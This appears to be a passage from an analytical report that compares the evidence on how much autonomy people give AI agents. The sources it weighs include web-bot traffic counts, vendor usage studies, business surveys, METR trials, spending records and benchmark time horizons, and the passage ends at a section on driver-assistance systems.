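Akamai reported that 48% of AI-bot activity between July and December 2025 was on commerce sites. The press release for the report, *Commerce Becomes the Epicenter for AI Bot Attacks and Agentic Fraud* (2026), misstated this as AI bots making up 47.9% of all commerce traffic. The trade press repeated the error, for example in Mitchell's *Akamai warns commerce is top target for AI bot attacks* (2026).

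Akamai's own numbers are inconsistent with the second version. Retailers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa received 26 billion AI-bot requests, or 12.4% of all AI-bot activity, so the total was about 210 billion and commerce's 48% share was about 100 billion. Commerce sites received more than 17 trillion bot requests in 2025, or around 8.5 trillion in half a year. If Akamai counts both in the same way, AI bots made up about 1.2% of bot traffic on commerce sites and a smaller share of all traffic.

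HUMAN Security's figure for agents has also shifted. In MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026), a HUMAN Security executive said that about 2% of the online traffic the company observed was agentic. The 1.7% in HUMAN Security's report is a share of AI-driven traffic only. If AI bots made up 4.2% of all traffic, as they did of Cloudflare's HTML requests, agents would account for about 0.07% of the total. The 2% figure is nearly 30 times higher.

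HUMAN Security's best-known statistic is that agent traffic grew 7,851% in a year, or about 80-fold. The company notes that the 2024 base was very low. Agents were still only about 0.6% of AI-driven traffic across all of 2025.

### What people ask a browser agent to do

Website logs can't show what the user wanted, but the agent's maker can see it. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Comet's maker, Perplexity, studied Comet from its launch on 9 July to 22 October 2025. They counted a query as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in an outside application such as email, so a web search alone did not count. A classifier sorted all the agentic queries of 100,000 randomly chosen users.

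| What the user asked for | Share of agentic queries |
|---|---|
| help with course exercises | 9.4% |
| create or edit a document or form | 6.6% |
| search for products | 6.4% |
| complete a job application | 2.3% |
| put goods in a shopping cart | 1.8% |
| buy goods or services | under 0.7% |
| send an email | 0.6% |
| book transport, lodging or a restaurant | 0.5% |

People mostly delegated work that was easy to undo. They asked Comet to fill a cart at least four times as often as to buy goods, and they asked for job applications more than three times as often as purchases of any kind. The smallest shares are rough because the classifier agreed with a reference set on only 81% of task labels, so a few mislabelled searches could account for much of a category below 1%.

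About 55% of queries were personal, 30% professional and 16% educational. Of those who used the agent, 28% were in digital technology and 12% were students. Users with access from launch made nine times as many agentic queries each as those who joined after Comet opened to everyone in October. These early users had paid for Perplexity's most expensive plan or been admitted from a waiting list, so the results may not describe ordinary users. The sample also leaves out business accounts, which probably lowers the professional share.

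Yang and colleagues' study of Comet measures what people asked the agent to do, not how independently it did it. They warn that a session that looks automated may be a small part of a job the user is mostly doing herself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* reports that Comet proceeds without further approval once a user starts it, while ChatGPT Agent stops for approval before sensitive operations. Perplexity's later study of agents' autonomy, also by Yang and colleagues, used data from Search and Computer, not Comet. The Comet results are a year old, and Perplexity began replacing the agent the day after the Comet study period ended.

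Shopping was 10% of Comet queries, yet retail sites received 47% of the agent traffic that HUMAN Security saw in 2025. One reason is that HUMAN Security monitors only its customers' sites, while about 40% of Comet queries took place on Google Docs, email services, LinkedIn and YouTube. Another is that one shopping request can involve many pages.

### One purchase, sixty pages

Suppose 1,000 people each buy a mixer, and 20 of them have an agent do the shopping. Someone shopping without an agent looks at a couple of shops and loads 8 pages, while an agent compares a dozen shops and loads 60.

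| Measure | Agents | People | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Page loads | 1,200 | 7,840 | 13% |
| All requests, if agents take only the HTML and browsers make 40 requests per page | 1,200 | 313,600 | 0.4% |

Counting page loads overstates the agents' share of purchases more than sixfold. Counting every request understates it fivefold, but only for agents that skip images and scripts. Comet loads pages in full, so its share would stay at 13%.

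Trends have the same problem. If a better agent needed only 30 pages per purchase, the agents' share of page loads would fall from 13% to 7%, even though people delegated just as many purchases. An analyst would need the average number of pages per purchase for agents and for people to convert page loads into purchases, and none of these companies publishes those averages.

Checkout pages are a better unit, since a buyer usually reaches them once, however many shops she compared. HUMAN Security found that 2.3% of agent traffic was on checkout pages and takes this as confirmation that agents now complete transactions without direct human involvement. But a visit to a checkout page doesn't show that an order went through, or that the agent rather than the user placed it. A shop could calculate the share of its orders that came from visits it identified as agents', but this would miss any agents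 it mistook for human customers.

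## Surveys, self-reports and spending records

Network operators see only the traffic that reaches their customers' sites, and an agent's vendor sees only its own product. Surveys can cover all the agents a company uses, from any vendor, as well as companies that use none and what companies plan to do next. They can also capture review that happens outside the product. If a developer has a colleague read an agent's changes before they go live, the agent's logs won't show this review, but either person could report it in a questionnaire. However, respondents have to remember or estimate what a log would have recorded.

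### How many steps an agent can take

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams for *Measuring Agents in Production*. They recruited survey respondents through an agent summit, a meetup, an online course and their professional networks. They received 306 valid responses and kept the 86 that described an agent in production or in a pilot.

Sixty of the 86 answered a question about steps. According to Pan and colleagues, 68% of these agents run at most ten steps before a human intervenes, and 47% at most four. They conclude that teams deliberately give up some capability to keep agents reliable. The interviews support this, since 16 of the 20 teams had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One insurance-approval agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and then identifies risks. Only one team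 let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated test environment.

The survey asked how many steps an agent "can execute autonomously until user input is required". The answers therefore give an upper limit, and an agent that can take hundreds of steps may usually stop after three. The questionnaire also defines users as whoever consumes the agent's output, and for 40% of the systems, these are mainly customers outside the organisation. A support agent that asks a customer for an order number at its third step would fall in the "four or fewer" group even if no employee looked at its work. The 68% may therefore overstate how closely companies oversee their agents.

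The sample is also small. Even if Pan and colleagues had drawn the 60 systems at random, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way. They offer their results as qualitative evidence, not as estimates of how common each practice is.

The interviews are probably more informative about oversight than the step counts. At one company, an agent recommends fixes for system failures and an engineer carries them out. At another, an agent with read-only access to the company's systems writes bug reports for engineers to review. Logs of either agent could show a complete run without an intervention, even though a person decides whether to act on its output.

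### What firms mean by using or scaling agents

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) asks, for a two-week period, "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in any of its business functions?" Firms can answer yes, no or do not know. The question lists virtual agents only as an example of AI, alongside machine learning and voice recognition, so a firm that uses AI to transcribe voicemail would give the same answer as one whose agent negotiates with suppliers.

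In the latest national figures, for 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% of businesses reported using AI, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of Census data by the consultant Kent Applied. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) calculated an average of 40.7% over the six most recent surveys for firms with at least 250 employees. Willison explains that each round goes to 200,000 of 1.2 million businesses, so any one business answers only once every twelve weeks.

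A longer supplement to the survey comes closer to measuring autonomy. It asks firms whether AI performed "a task previously done by an employee", enhanced an employee's task or introduced a new task. These categories are similar to the split between automation and augmentation in Anthropic's data. Firms that choose the first option then say whether AI took over a small, moderate or large number of tasks. The supplement doesn't ask whether anyone checks the results.

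The consulting firm McKinsey asks about agents directly in its survey for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). The question begins, "To what extent is your organization using AI agents", and defines agents as systems built on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) that take real-world actions and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Respondents place each business function in a phase, such as experimenting, piloting or scaling. The survey ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries.

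At organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% of respondents reported scaling agents in one or more functions, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. No more than 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in any single function, so companies scaling agents tend to do so in only some departments.

Tinkoff and colleagues do not define "scaling" in the report, and neither the word nor the definition of an agent specifies a level of supervision. A bank would be scaling agents if its agent drafted summaries of 100,000 calls and an employee approved each summary, or if its agent closed accounts with nobody watching. The survey also includes a question about whether organisations have determined when a model's output needs human validation. The answers would show whether a company has a rule about supervision but not how often staff follow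 it.

About 29% of McKinsey's respondents reported scaling agents, on a rough average of the two size groups, which is more than the share of US firms that the Census Bureau found using AI of any kind. The surveys cover different populations. The Census figure gives every firm equal weight, and most firms are small, while over a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Weighting by employment raises the Census figure. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that those firms employed 32% of workers.

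Other surveys of the same period differ even more. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively use AI, although the executives themselves used it an average of 1.5 hours a week. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey of individuals in which about 41% used generative AI for work. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the disagreement mostly to measurement. Until October 2025, for instance, the Census question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* notes that this wording left out uses such as hiring and accounting. The Census Bureau's broader question covers these uses, but its results can't be used to continue the old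 series.

Surveys can ask about intentions, which logs cannot record, and firms' stated plans have recently predicted AI adoption well. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and about that share had adopted it by the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). In the last quarter of 2025, over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were doing so in the second quarter of 2026, as TechInformed reports from a government working paper. Earlier forecasts were less accurate. In 2023, firms expected the share to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. The totals could also match even if some firms dropped their plans, because others may have adopted AI without planning to. The Census Bureau also asks firms with no plans to use AI for their reasons, such as cost, privacy or a belief that AI doesn't apply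 to their business. Vendors cannot learn these reasons from telemetry because these firms generate none.

### Perceived and measured speed

People can be badly wrong about their own work with AI. In an early 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR chose at random whether they could use AI tools for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that it had cut their time by about a fifth.

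METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new developers 4% less. Both confidence intervals (−38% to +9% and −15% to +9%) include zero.

METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because people increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they withheld some tasks for that reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put some people off. The first trial remains good evidence that confident self-reports can be wrong about the direction of an effect, but it doesn't show that developers in 2026 still overestimate AI's benefit by 40 points.

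The second trial also had a problem that grows with autonomy. Some developers struggled to report how long a task took because they worked on something else while the agent ran. If the shop's developer had answered customers during the agent's 40-minute turn, she could honestly have reported either 40 minutes for the task or only the few minutes she spent writing the instruction and stopping the agent.

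In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers to estimate how AI affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. When asked about the value of their work, respondents gave median increases of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. They put the increase in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR's first trial was finding a slowdown at about that time. Both results could be right, since the survey covered mostly different people and used a different measure, but METR suspects that some of the survey answers are too high. It examined seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions about value. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

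Neither trial tested whether people misjudge how closely they supervise agents. They seem likely to, since a developer who clicks "approve" 80 times in an afternoon may remember this as having checked the agent's work. In its survey, METR asked respondents which permissions they give their agents and how they review the output, but its published analysis doesn't cover the answers. Comparing answers like these with the same people's session logs would show how far to trust surveys of oversight.

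### Answers linked to usage

Anthropic has made a comparison of this kind, though not for supervision. It launched its Economic Index Survey in April 2026 and linked the answers to records from mid-May to early June, sampling up to 20 sessions per person. After excluding anyone with fewer than five sessions, it had about 9,700 respondents. They are not typical workers, since about 30% have computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% are women.

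The survey asked people what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today, with five possible answers from almost none to nearly all. Anthropic compared the answers with "observed exposure", the share of an occupation's tasks that it already sees people doing with Claude. People in occupations with higher observed exposure reported that AI could do more, as did people who delegated more in their sessions. Anthropic notes that delegating may teach people what AI can do, but people who already believe AI is capable may also delegate more.

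Reported exposure is consistently higher than observed exposure. Some of this gap is expected, because the survey asks what AI could do, while the records show what people did with one company's products, and respondents may also use other companies' products. Anthropic adds that nobody does every task in their occupation and that the survey reaches heavier users. Overconfidence could also contribute, but the comparison can't separate it from these other causes. Respondents with at least 15 years of experience put the share about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year of work, either because they judge AI's limits better or because they have harder jobs.

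The records can also give a wrong idea of who is delegating. Managers make up 23% of respondents, but only 4% of sessions involve management tasks, because managers mostly use Claude for other tasks. A manager who writes a script would look like a programmer to someone analyzing only the conversations.

Heavy delegators were more optimistic about their pay, job security and the meaning of their work, and reported learning as much as everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that the learning result is self-assessed and doesn't rule out skill erosion. METR's first trial is a good reason to take that caveat seriously. Anthropic could use the same link between answers and sessions to find out how often people check delegated work.

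### What weekends show

Spending and usage records do not depend on people's memories. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and spending software, can see when its business customers use AI. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (1 December 2026), Kharazian argues that if agents were working around the clock, AI use would be spread more evenly over the week than other business activity. Instead, Sunday's share of weekly tokens fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5% share of card transactions. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

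The figures are compatible with more round-the-clock use than this suggests. An agent that ran at a constant rate would do a seventh of its work, or 14.3%, on Sundays. If all other AI use stopped on Sundays, constant agents could account for up to 44% of tokens (6.3 ÷ 14.3). If other use had a Sunday share of 5%, which is more plausible, they would account for about 14%. The upper limit was 69% at the end of 2025, but a falling Sunday share doesn't mean that weekend use shrank. If total tokens tripled over the period, Sunday's tokens almost doubled. Early users may also have included a larger share of enthusiasts who worked weekends, with later adopters keeping office hours.

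A reader commenting on the post as Foundation's Edge raised a more basic objection, that work itself arrives on weekdays. An agent that closed every customer-service ticket without help would still use most of its tokens from Monday to Friday, so a low Sunday share doesn't show whether an employee supervises the agent. The commenter suggests recording who started each run and who acted on its output.

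The objection is strong for customer service and weaker for software. Customers may stop writing on Friday evening, but unfinished coding tasks are still there on Saturday, and a company whose agents needed no supervision would have little reason to leave them idle. Ramp's data is therefore better evidence against the "software factories" that Kharazian mentions than against unattended support agents. Even for software, a company might hold its agents back because nobody is there to review the code, or because it wants to limit spending. In either case, people would still set the pace, but they would not necessarily be watching the agents run.

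Anthropic's June 2026 data also shows a weekly pattern, but in a different measure, the share of conversations that were personal. In chat and Cowork, this share rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. It followed a similar pattern in Claude Code and the API, but was lower. In Claude Code, work on the internal structure of software and on data storage fell most at weekends, while work on AI agent design, quantitative trading and games rose most.

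These are shares of conversations, and Anthropic does not give daily totals, so they can't show directly how much work stops. If people had as many personal conversations on a Sunday as on a weekday, work and coursework would have fallen to about 56% of their weekday level. Ramp's Sunday token use is about 36% of its weekday level, if Saturdays are similar. The gap may arise because people also have fewer personal conversations at weekends, which would lower the 56% estimate, or because long agent runs, which use many tokens, fall more than short chats do. Business use follows the working week in both companies' data, but the objection about when work arrives applies to both. For example, an app built on Claude would receive more personal questions on a Saturday even if it ran without staff.

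### Which source suits which question

METR recommends that AI companies survey managers or productivity researchers instead of relying on individual staff, because managers and researchers may give less biased answers about a team's productivity gains. The choice of respondent also matters when measuring autonomy. Executives know whether their company has deployed agents, but the employees who use them are more likely to know whether anyone reads the output.

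| Question | Best-placed source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How many firms use AI, and why do others not? | Census survey | doesn't separate agents from other AI |
| Are large companies moving agents beyond trials? | McKinsey survey | leaves "scaling" to the respondent |
| Where do people check an agent's work outside the product? | Pan and colleagues' interviews | 20 teams, mostly in the Americas |
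| Does AI save time on a given task? | METR's randomised trials | hard to run when people refuse to work without AI |
| What do people who delegate a lot believe about AI? | Anthropic's linked survey | one vendor's users |
| When do businesses use AI? | Ramp's token records | don't show who started or supervised the work |

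## Benchmark time horizons compared with autonomy in deployment

Usage records show how much autonomy people give agents, but not how much the agents could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic tried to compare the two, using METR's time horizon for one of Anthropic's models and the length of Claude Code's longest turns. It concluded that people give agents less autonomy than the models can handle.

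### How METR builds a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's method, which starts by timing people with relevant expertise on a set of software and research tasks. The tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR then runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

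One way to write such a curve uses odds, the number of successes to expect for each failure:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)<sup>k</sup>

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are one to one, or 50%. For an invented model with a horizon of five hours and a k of 0.6, the curve gives these success rates:

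| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 5 hours | 50% |
| 10 hours | 40% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The model's 50% horizon is five hours, and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Because it fails one in five half-hour tasks, people cannot rely on it for all tasks under five hours. It can also finish tasks much longer than five hours, including more than one in five week-long tasks.

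### The latest values and their limits

The original paper gave OpenAI's o3 model a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and found that the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR updated its estimates in November 2026 using longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that cites The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

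Long horizons are much less certain than short ones. The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In May, METR warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and probably cost over a million dollars. The human times for the longest tasks in the November update are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If people could do the "week-long" tasks in three days, the horizon would be shorter by about the same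 proportion.

Changes to the shorter tasks have had less effect. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a revised task set for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and most of the new values fell within the original margins of error.

The tasks also cover a narrow range of work. All the original ones involved software or research, and METR has found progress easiest to measure where a program can check the answer. In the November update, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon of a working week therefore doesn't mean an agent could replace an employee for a week.

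The time a task takes a human also depends on which humans METR times. According to the writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR's figures reflect a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist in the field might be up to ten times as fast. A task that METR counts as five hours could take as little as 30 minutes for the person who would actually delegate it.

### Five hours against 42 minutes

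METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, the figure discussed in the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026). Anthropic compared this with the length of Claude Code turns, about one in 1,000 of which lasts longer than roughly 42 minutes. The horizon is based on how long a person would need for the task, while the turn length is how long the agent spent working.

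Suppose the shop's developer asks her agent to move the customer records to a new database, a job that would take her five hours, and the agent finishes in 20 minutes. METR would call this a five-hour task. Anthropic's telemetry would record a 20-minute turn, less than half the length of the extreme turns, even though the job was at the edge of what the model could do.

The agent in this example works 15 times as fast as she does. At that speed, a 42-minute turn contains 10.5 hours of human work, which is twice the horizon. The turn would match the horizon if the agent worked about seven times as fast as a person. Perplexity's figures for its Computer agent imply that it works about ten times as fast. If Claude Code were similar, its 42-minute turns would contain about seven hours of human work and its median turn about eight minutes. This conversion between different products is very rough,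 but it means the longest turns may already match or exceed the horizon.

Anthropic acknowledges this problem in a footnote to its post, saying that it doesn't "attempt to reason across these metrics" and included the comparison only for readers who might wonder why its numbers are so much lower. Yet in the main text it concludes that the two kinds of evidence together suggest people give models less latitude than they can handle. The caution in the footnote is justified, so this conclusion needs other support.

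### The deployment overhang and its rivals

Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy that models can handle and the autonomy they exercise. If the gap is large, agents could become much more independent without any new model, because users changed their habits or a company changed a setting.

Anthropic bases its claim of an overhang mainly on the smooth rise in the length of the longest turns and the fall in interventions by its own staff, but better models could have produced either result without an overhang.

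Johnston and colleagues at OpenAI offer better evidence, arguing that if model capability alone determined how people use a model, those with access to the same one would use it in similar ways. In June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the output tokens that OpenAI's workers generated across Codex and ChatGPT, compared with 63.3% for organisational customers and 16.5% for individuals. Other users could therefore probably delegate more to agents than they do. But OpenAI's workers have different jobs and no usage limits, and heavy use doesn't show that the agents' work was good.

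The gap between benchmarks and use has at least five other explanations, two of which imply that benchmarks overstate what agents can do at work.

**Real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks.** A benchmark task comes with complete instructions and a clear test of success, but the shop's developer might not have mentioned, or even remembered, that the accountant needs the old invoice layout. Naam estimates from the companies' own data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that projections from METR's benchmark are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

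Those ratios probably exaggerate the effect of messiness. Naam compares measured success at the companies with a projection from a general index of AI capability, not with METR's direct measurements. If specialists are ten times as fast as the people METR timed, that alone would reduce the gaps to about four-fold and three-fold. Naam also had to raise OpenAI's figure to allow for vague or impossible requests and broken tools, though a supervisor would need to deal with those problems in practice.

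A 50% success rate is too low for much real work. If a job has five parts and the agent has a 50% chance of completing each, it completes all five 3% of the time. At 80% per part, the figure is 33%. For work that has to be right, the comparison should use the 80% horizon or a stricter one. In the invented example above, using the 80% horizon cuts five hours to 30 minutes.

Delegating to an agent with a low success rate can still save time if failures are quick to spot. Suppose a failed attempt is worthless, and the user catches every failure and then does the job herself. Delegating saves her time on average if the success rate multiplied by the time the job would take her exceeds the time she spends instructing the agent and checking its work. For a five-hour job and a 50% success rate, she saves time on average if instructing and checking take less than two and a half hours.

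This makes the time needed to check an agent's work a strong explanation for the differences between professions. Testing a change to a website may take 20 minutes, while a lawyer may need three hours to compare a contract with its sources. An agent with the same success rate on five-hour jobs in both fields would save the developer time but make the lawyer's work take longer. Anthropic similarly argues that software is unusually easy to test and that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance. The models may well be able to do some of the lawyer's work unsupervised, but she has no quick way to find out which parts.

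People often want something small, and a user who asks which file sends the order confirmations is not holding the agent back. Small requests are probably the main reason the median turn is so short, so the median is weak evidence about whether there is an overhang. In Johnston and colleagues' data, the first turn of a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take a person over an hour. Users tend to hand over the big job first, and their smaller follow-up requests lower the typical turn length.

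**Product defaults** such as Claude Code's approval requests limit how autonomously some people use agents. Unlike messy tasks or low success rates, this explanation supports Anthropic's claim, because a default can give an agent less autonomy than the model could handle and the user would accept.

An overhang probably exists for software work that is quick to check, but its size is unknown. The five-hour benchmark figure and the 42-minute deployment figure measure different things, and the other explanations account for much of the apparent gap between them.

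### Real work rated in human terms

Some developers avoid the problem of units by estimating how long a person would need to do the tasks that users give their agents. These developers are rating their own products, usually with their own models.

Johnston and colleagues used gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify tasks by how much hands-on work they would take a person, excluding waiting, approvals and the agent's own running time. From December 2025 to May 2026, the share of active individual users who sent at least one request that would take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. The share who sent at least one that would take an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

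These are shares of users, not requests, so they rise if people send more requests. If one request in 100 is an eight-hour job, about 10% of people who send ten requests a month will send at least one such job, as will about 26% of those who send 30. More requests alone would explain the whole rise from 2.1% to 25.6% only if each user sent about 14 times as many, so people almost certainly began to ask for bigger jobs as well.

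The estimates are uncertain. To check them, the researchers had the model rate 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers. Codeforces problems are short and self-contained, so this is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate for eight-hour jobs in a real project. The measure also covers only what people asked for, so an agent that failed after three minutes at an eight-hour request would count as much as one that succeeded.

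OpenAI's *Research acceleration* also reports its agents' success rates on its own researchers' tasks. In October 2026, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. These figures are similar enough in kind to METR's that the same type of curve can be fitted to them. The last two rows of the table come from such fits, which treat the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints of each range on a logarithmic scale.

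| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The 80% values are very rough because they rest on only two points for each month and lie far outside the range that OpenAI reported. But Naam, who used more of OpenAI's data, also found slow growth at 80%. Agents seem to have become much more likely to finish long research tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. This would give people a reason to keep supervising them.

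A horizon of 2.2 hours is about an eighteenth of the working week that METR's update suggests. If OpenAI's researchers were ten times as fast as the people METR times, the gap would shrink to less than a factor of two. Nobody has measured this difference in speed for these tasks, and it matters more than any other number in the comparison.

The average also combines kinds of work with very different success rates. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. The rates depend on which tasks researchers choose to give the agents. If researchers delegate harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rates understate the improvement, and if they keep the hardest work for themselves, the rates overstate what agents could do across all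 research.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures who led the work rather than how long it would take. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Claude works under human supervision even when it leads, so the index is closer to the share of decisions an agent makes than to the share of work it does alone.

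METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the same company from outside. Staff told METR that research there advanced mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more, according to Infobae's Spanish-language account, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This is compatible with the index, since people can still direct and check work that Claude leads. METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI use. That estimate measures pace rather than autonomy, since heavily supervised agents could also speed up research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't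 check these conclusions.

### How well benchmarks match real work

Any claim that agents could do more work unsupervised depends on which tasks the benchmarks include. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) examined 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to occupations and work activities in O*NET, a US government database. The benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. The researchers estimate that management work is 88% digital and legal work 70%, but these fields make up only 1.4% and 0.3% of the benchmark examples. They suggest that benchmark designers favour work with clear instructions and easily verified results.

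Any overhang measured on benchmarks is therefore mostly in software. There is too little evidence about what agents can do for legal assistants or managers to say whether these users give agents less autonomy than the agents could handle.

Wang and colleagues also object to human time as a measure of difficulty, because it mixes the demands of the task with the ability of the person. They count steps instead. A program divides the record of an agent's run into a hierarchy of meaningful steps, so that a dozen clicks to change the fonts in a set of slides become one step. A task's complexity is the number of smallest steps it contains. They then define an agent's autonomy as the highest complexity at which it still reaches a chosen success rate:

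autonomy = the largest k for which the success rate at complexity k is at least H

If an agent succeeds on 90% of two-step tasks, 82% of four-step tasks and 60% of six-step tasks, and the success threshold H is 80%, its autonomy is four. One weakness of this rule is that success may not fall steadily as the number of steps rises. An agent that succeeded on 70% of four-step tasks and 81% of six-step tasks would have an autonomy of six, despite missing the threshold at four. The step counts are also approximate. When the researchers had a language model compare tasks at neighbouring levels, it rated the higher-level task more complex 82.6% of the time.

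Agents' success rates on the benchmarks fell sharply as tasks became more complex, even in software engineering, where agents do best. Few tasks outside computing, business and office work had more than six steps, so the benchmarks can't show whether agents could handle longer jobs in other fields.

Despite its name, this is a measure of capability. Wang and colleagues use it to recommend that when an agent is likely to fail a whole job too often, users split the job into simpler parts and delegate those. A user who followed this advice would have many short turns with a human check between them. In her telemetry, the agent would appear to have unused capacity, although she would be giving it as much as it could reliably handle.

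### A test that would measure the overhang

An employer could measure the overhang by having agents do the same kinds of real work with and without supervision. It would draw tasks from its ordinary backlog, ask staff who know the work to estimate how long each would take them, and randomly assign each task to one of two groups. In one group, an employee would supervise the agent as usual. In the other, the agent would work to the end without intervention, and an employee would check the result only afterwards. Reviewers who didn't know which group a result came from would grade it, and the employer would count the faults that appeared over the following months. It would also record all the time people spent on instructions, supervision, checks and repairs.

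If the unsupervised results were as good and took less human time, the supervision would have been unnecessary and the overhang would be real for that kind of work. If they were worse, the gap between the groups would measure the benefit of supervision. Detecting a fall in success from 80% to 70% would take about 290 tasks in each group, which is feasible for a large software team. Employees would have to avoid intervening, and METR's developer trials show how easily people's preferences can disrupt such a study. The employer would also have to exclude irreversible actions or run the agents on copies of its systems, so the results would not cover the tasks for which supervision matters most.

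A vendor could test the effect of defaults more easily. It could turn on auto-approve for low-risk actions in a random half of new accounts that agreed to take part, then compare the two groups' run lengths, discarded work and later faults. If the groups soon behaved alike, users' own choices would explain most of how much autonomy agents get, whereas a large, lasting difference would mean that the default explains most of it.

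## How much driving is handed to driver-assistance systems

Researchers who study driver assistance film the driver, so they can often tell whether the driver was watching while the system worked, which studies of software agents rarely show about their users.

Tesla's Autopilot, General Motors' Super Cruise and Volvo's Pilot Assist steer and control the car's speed at the same time. Engineers class them as Level 2 systems, which means the driver must watch the road and stays responsible throughout. Adaptive cruise control, which handles only speed and following distance, is Level 1.

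### What cameras add to a log

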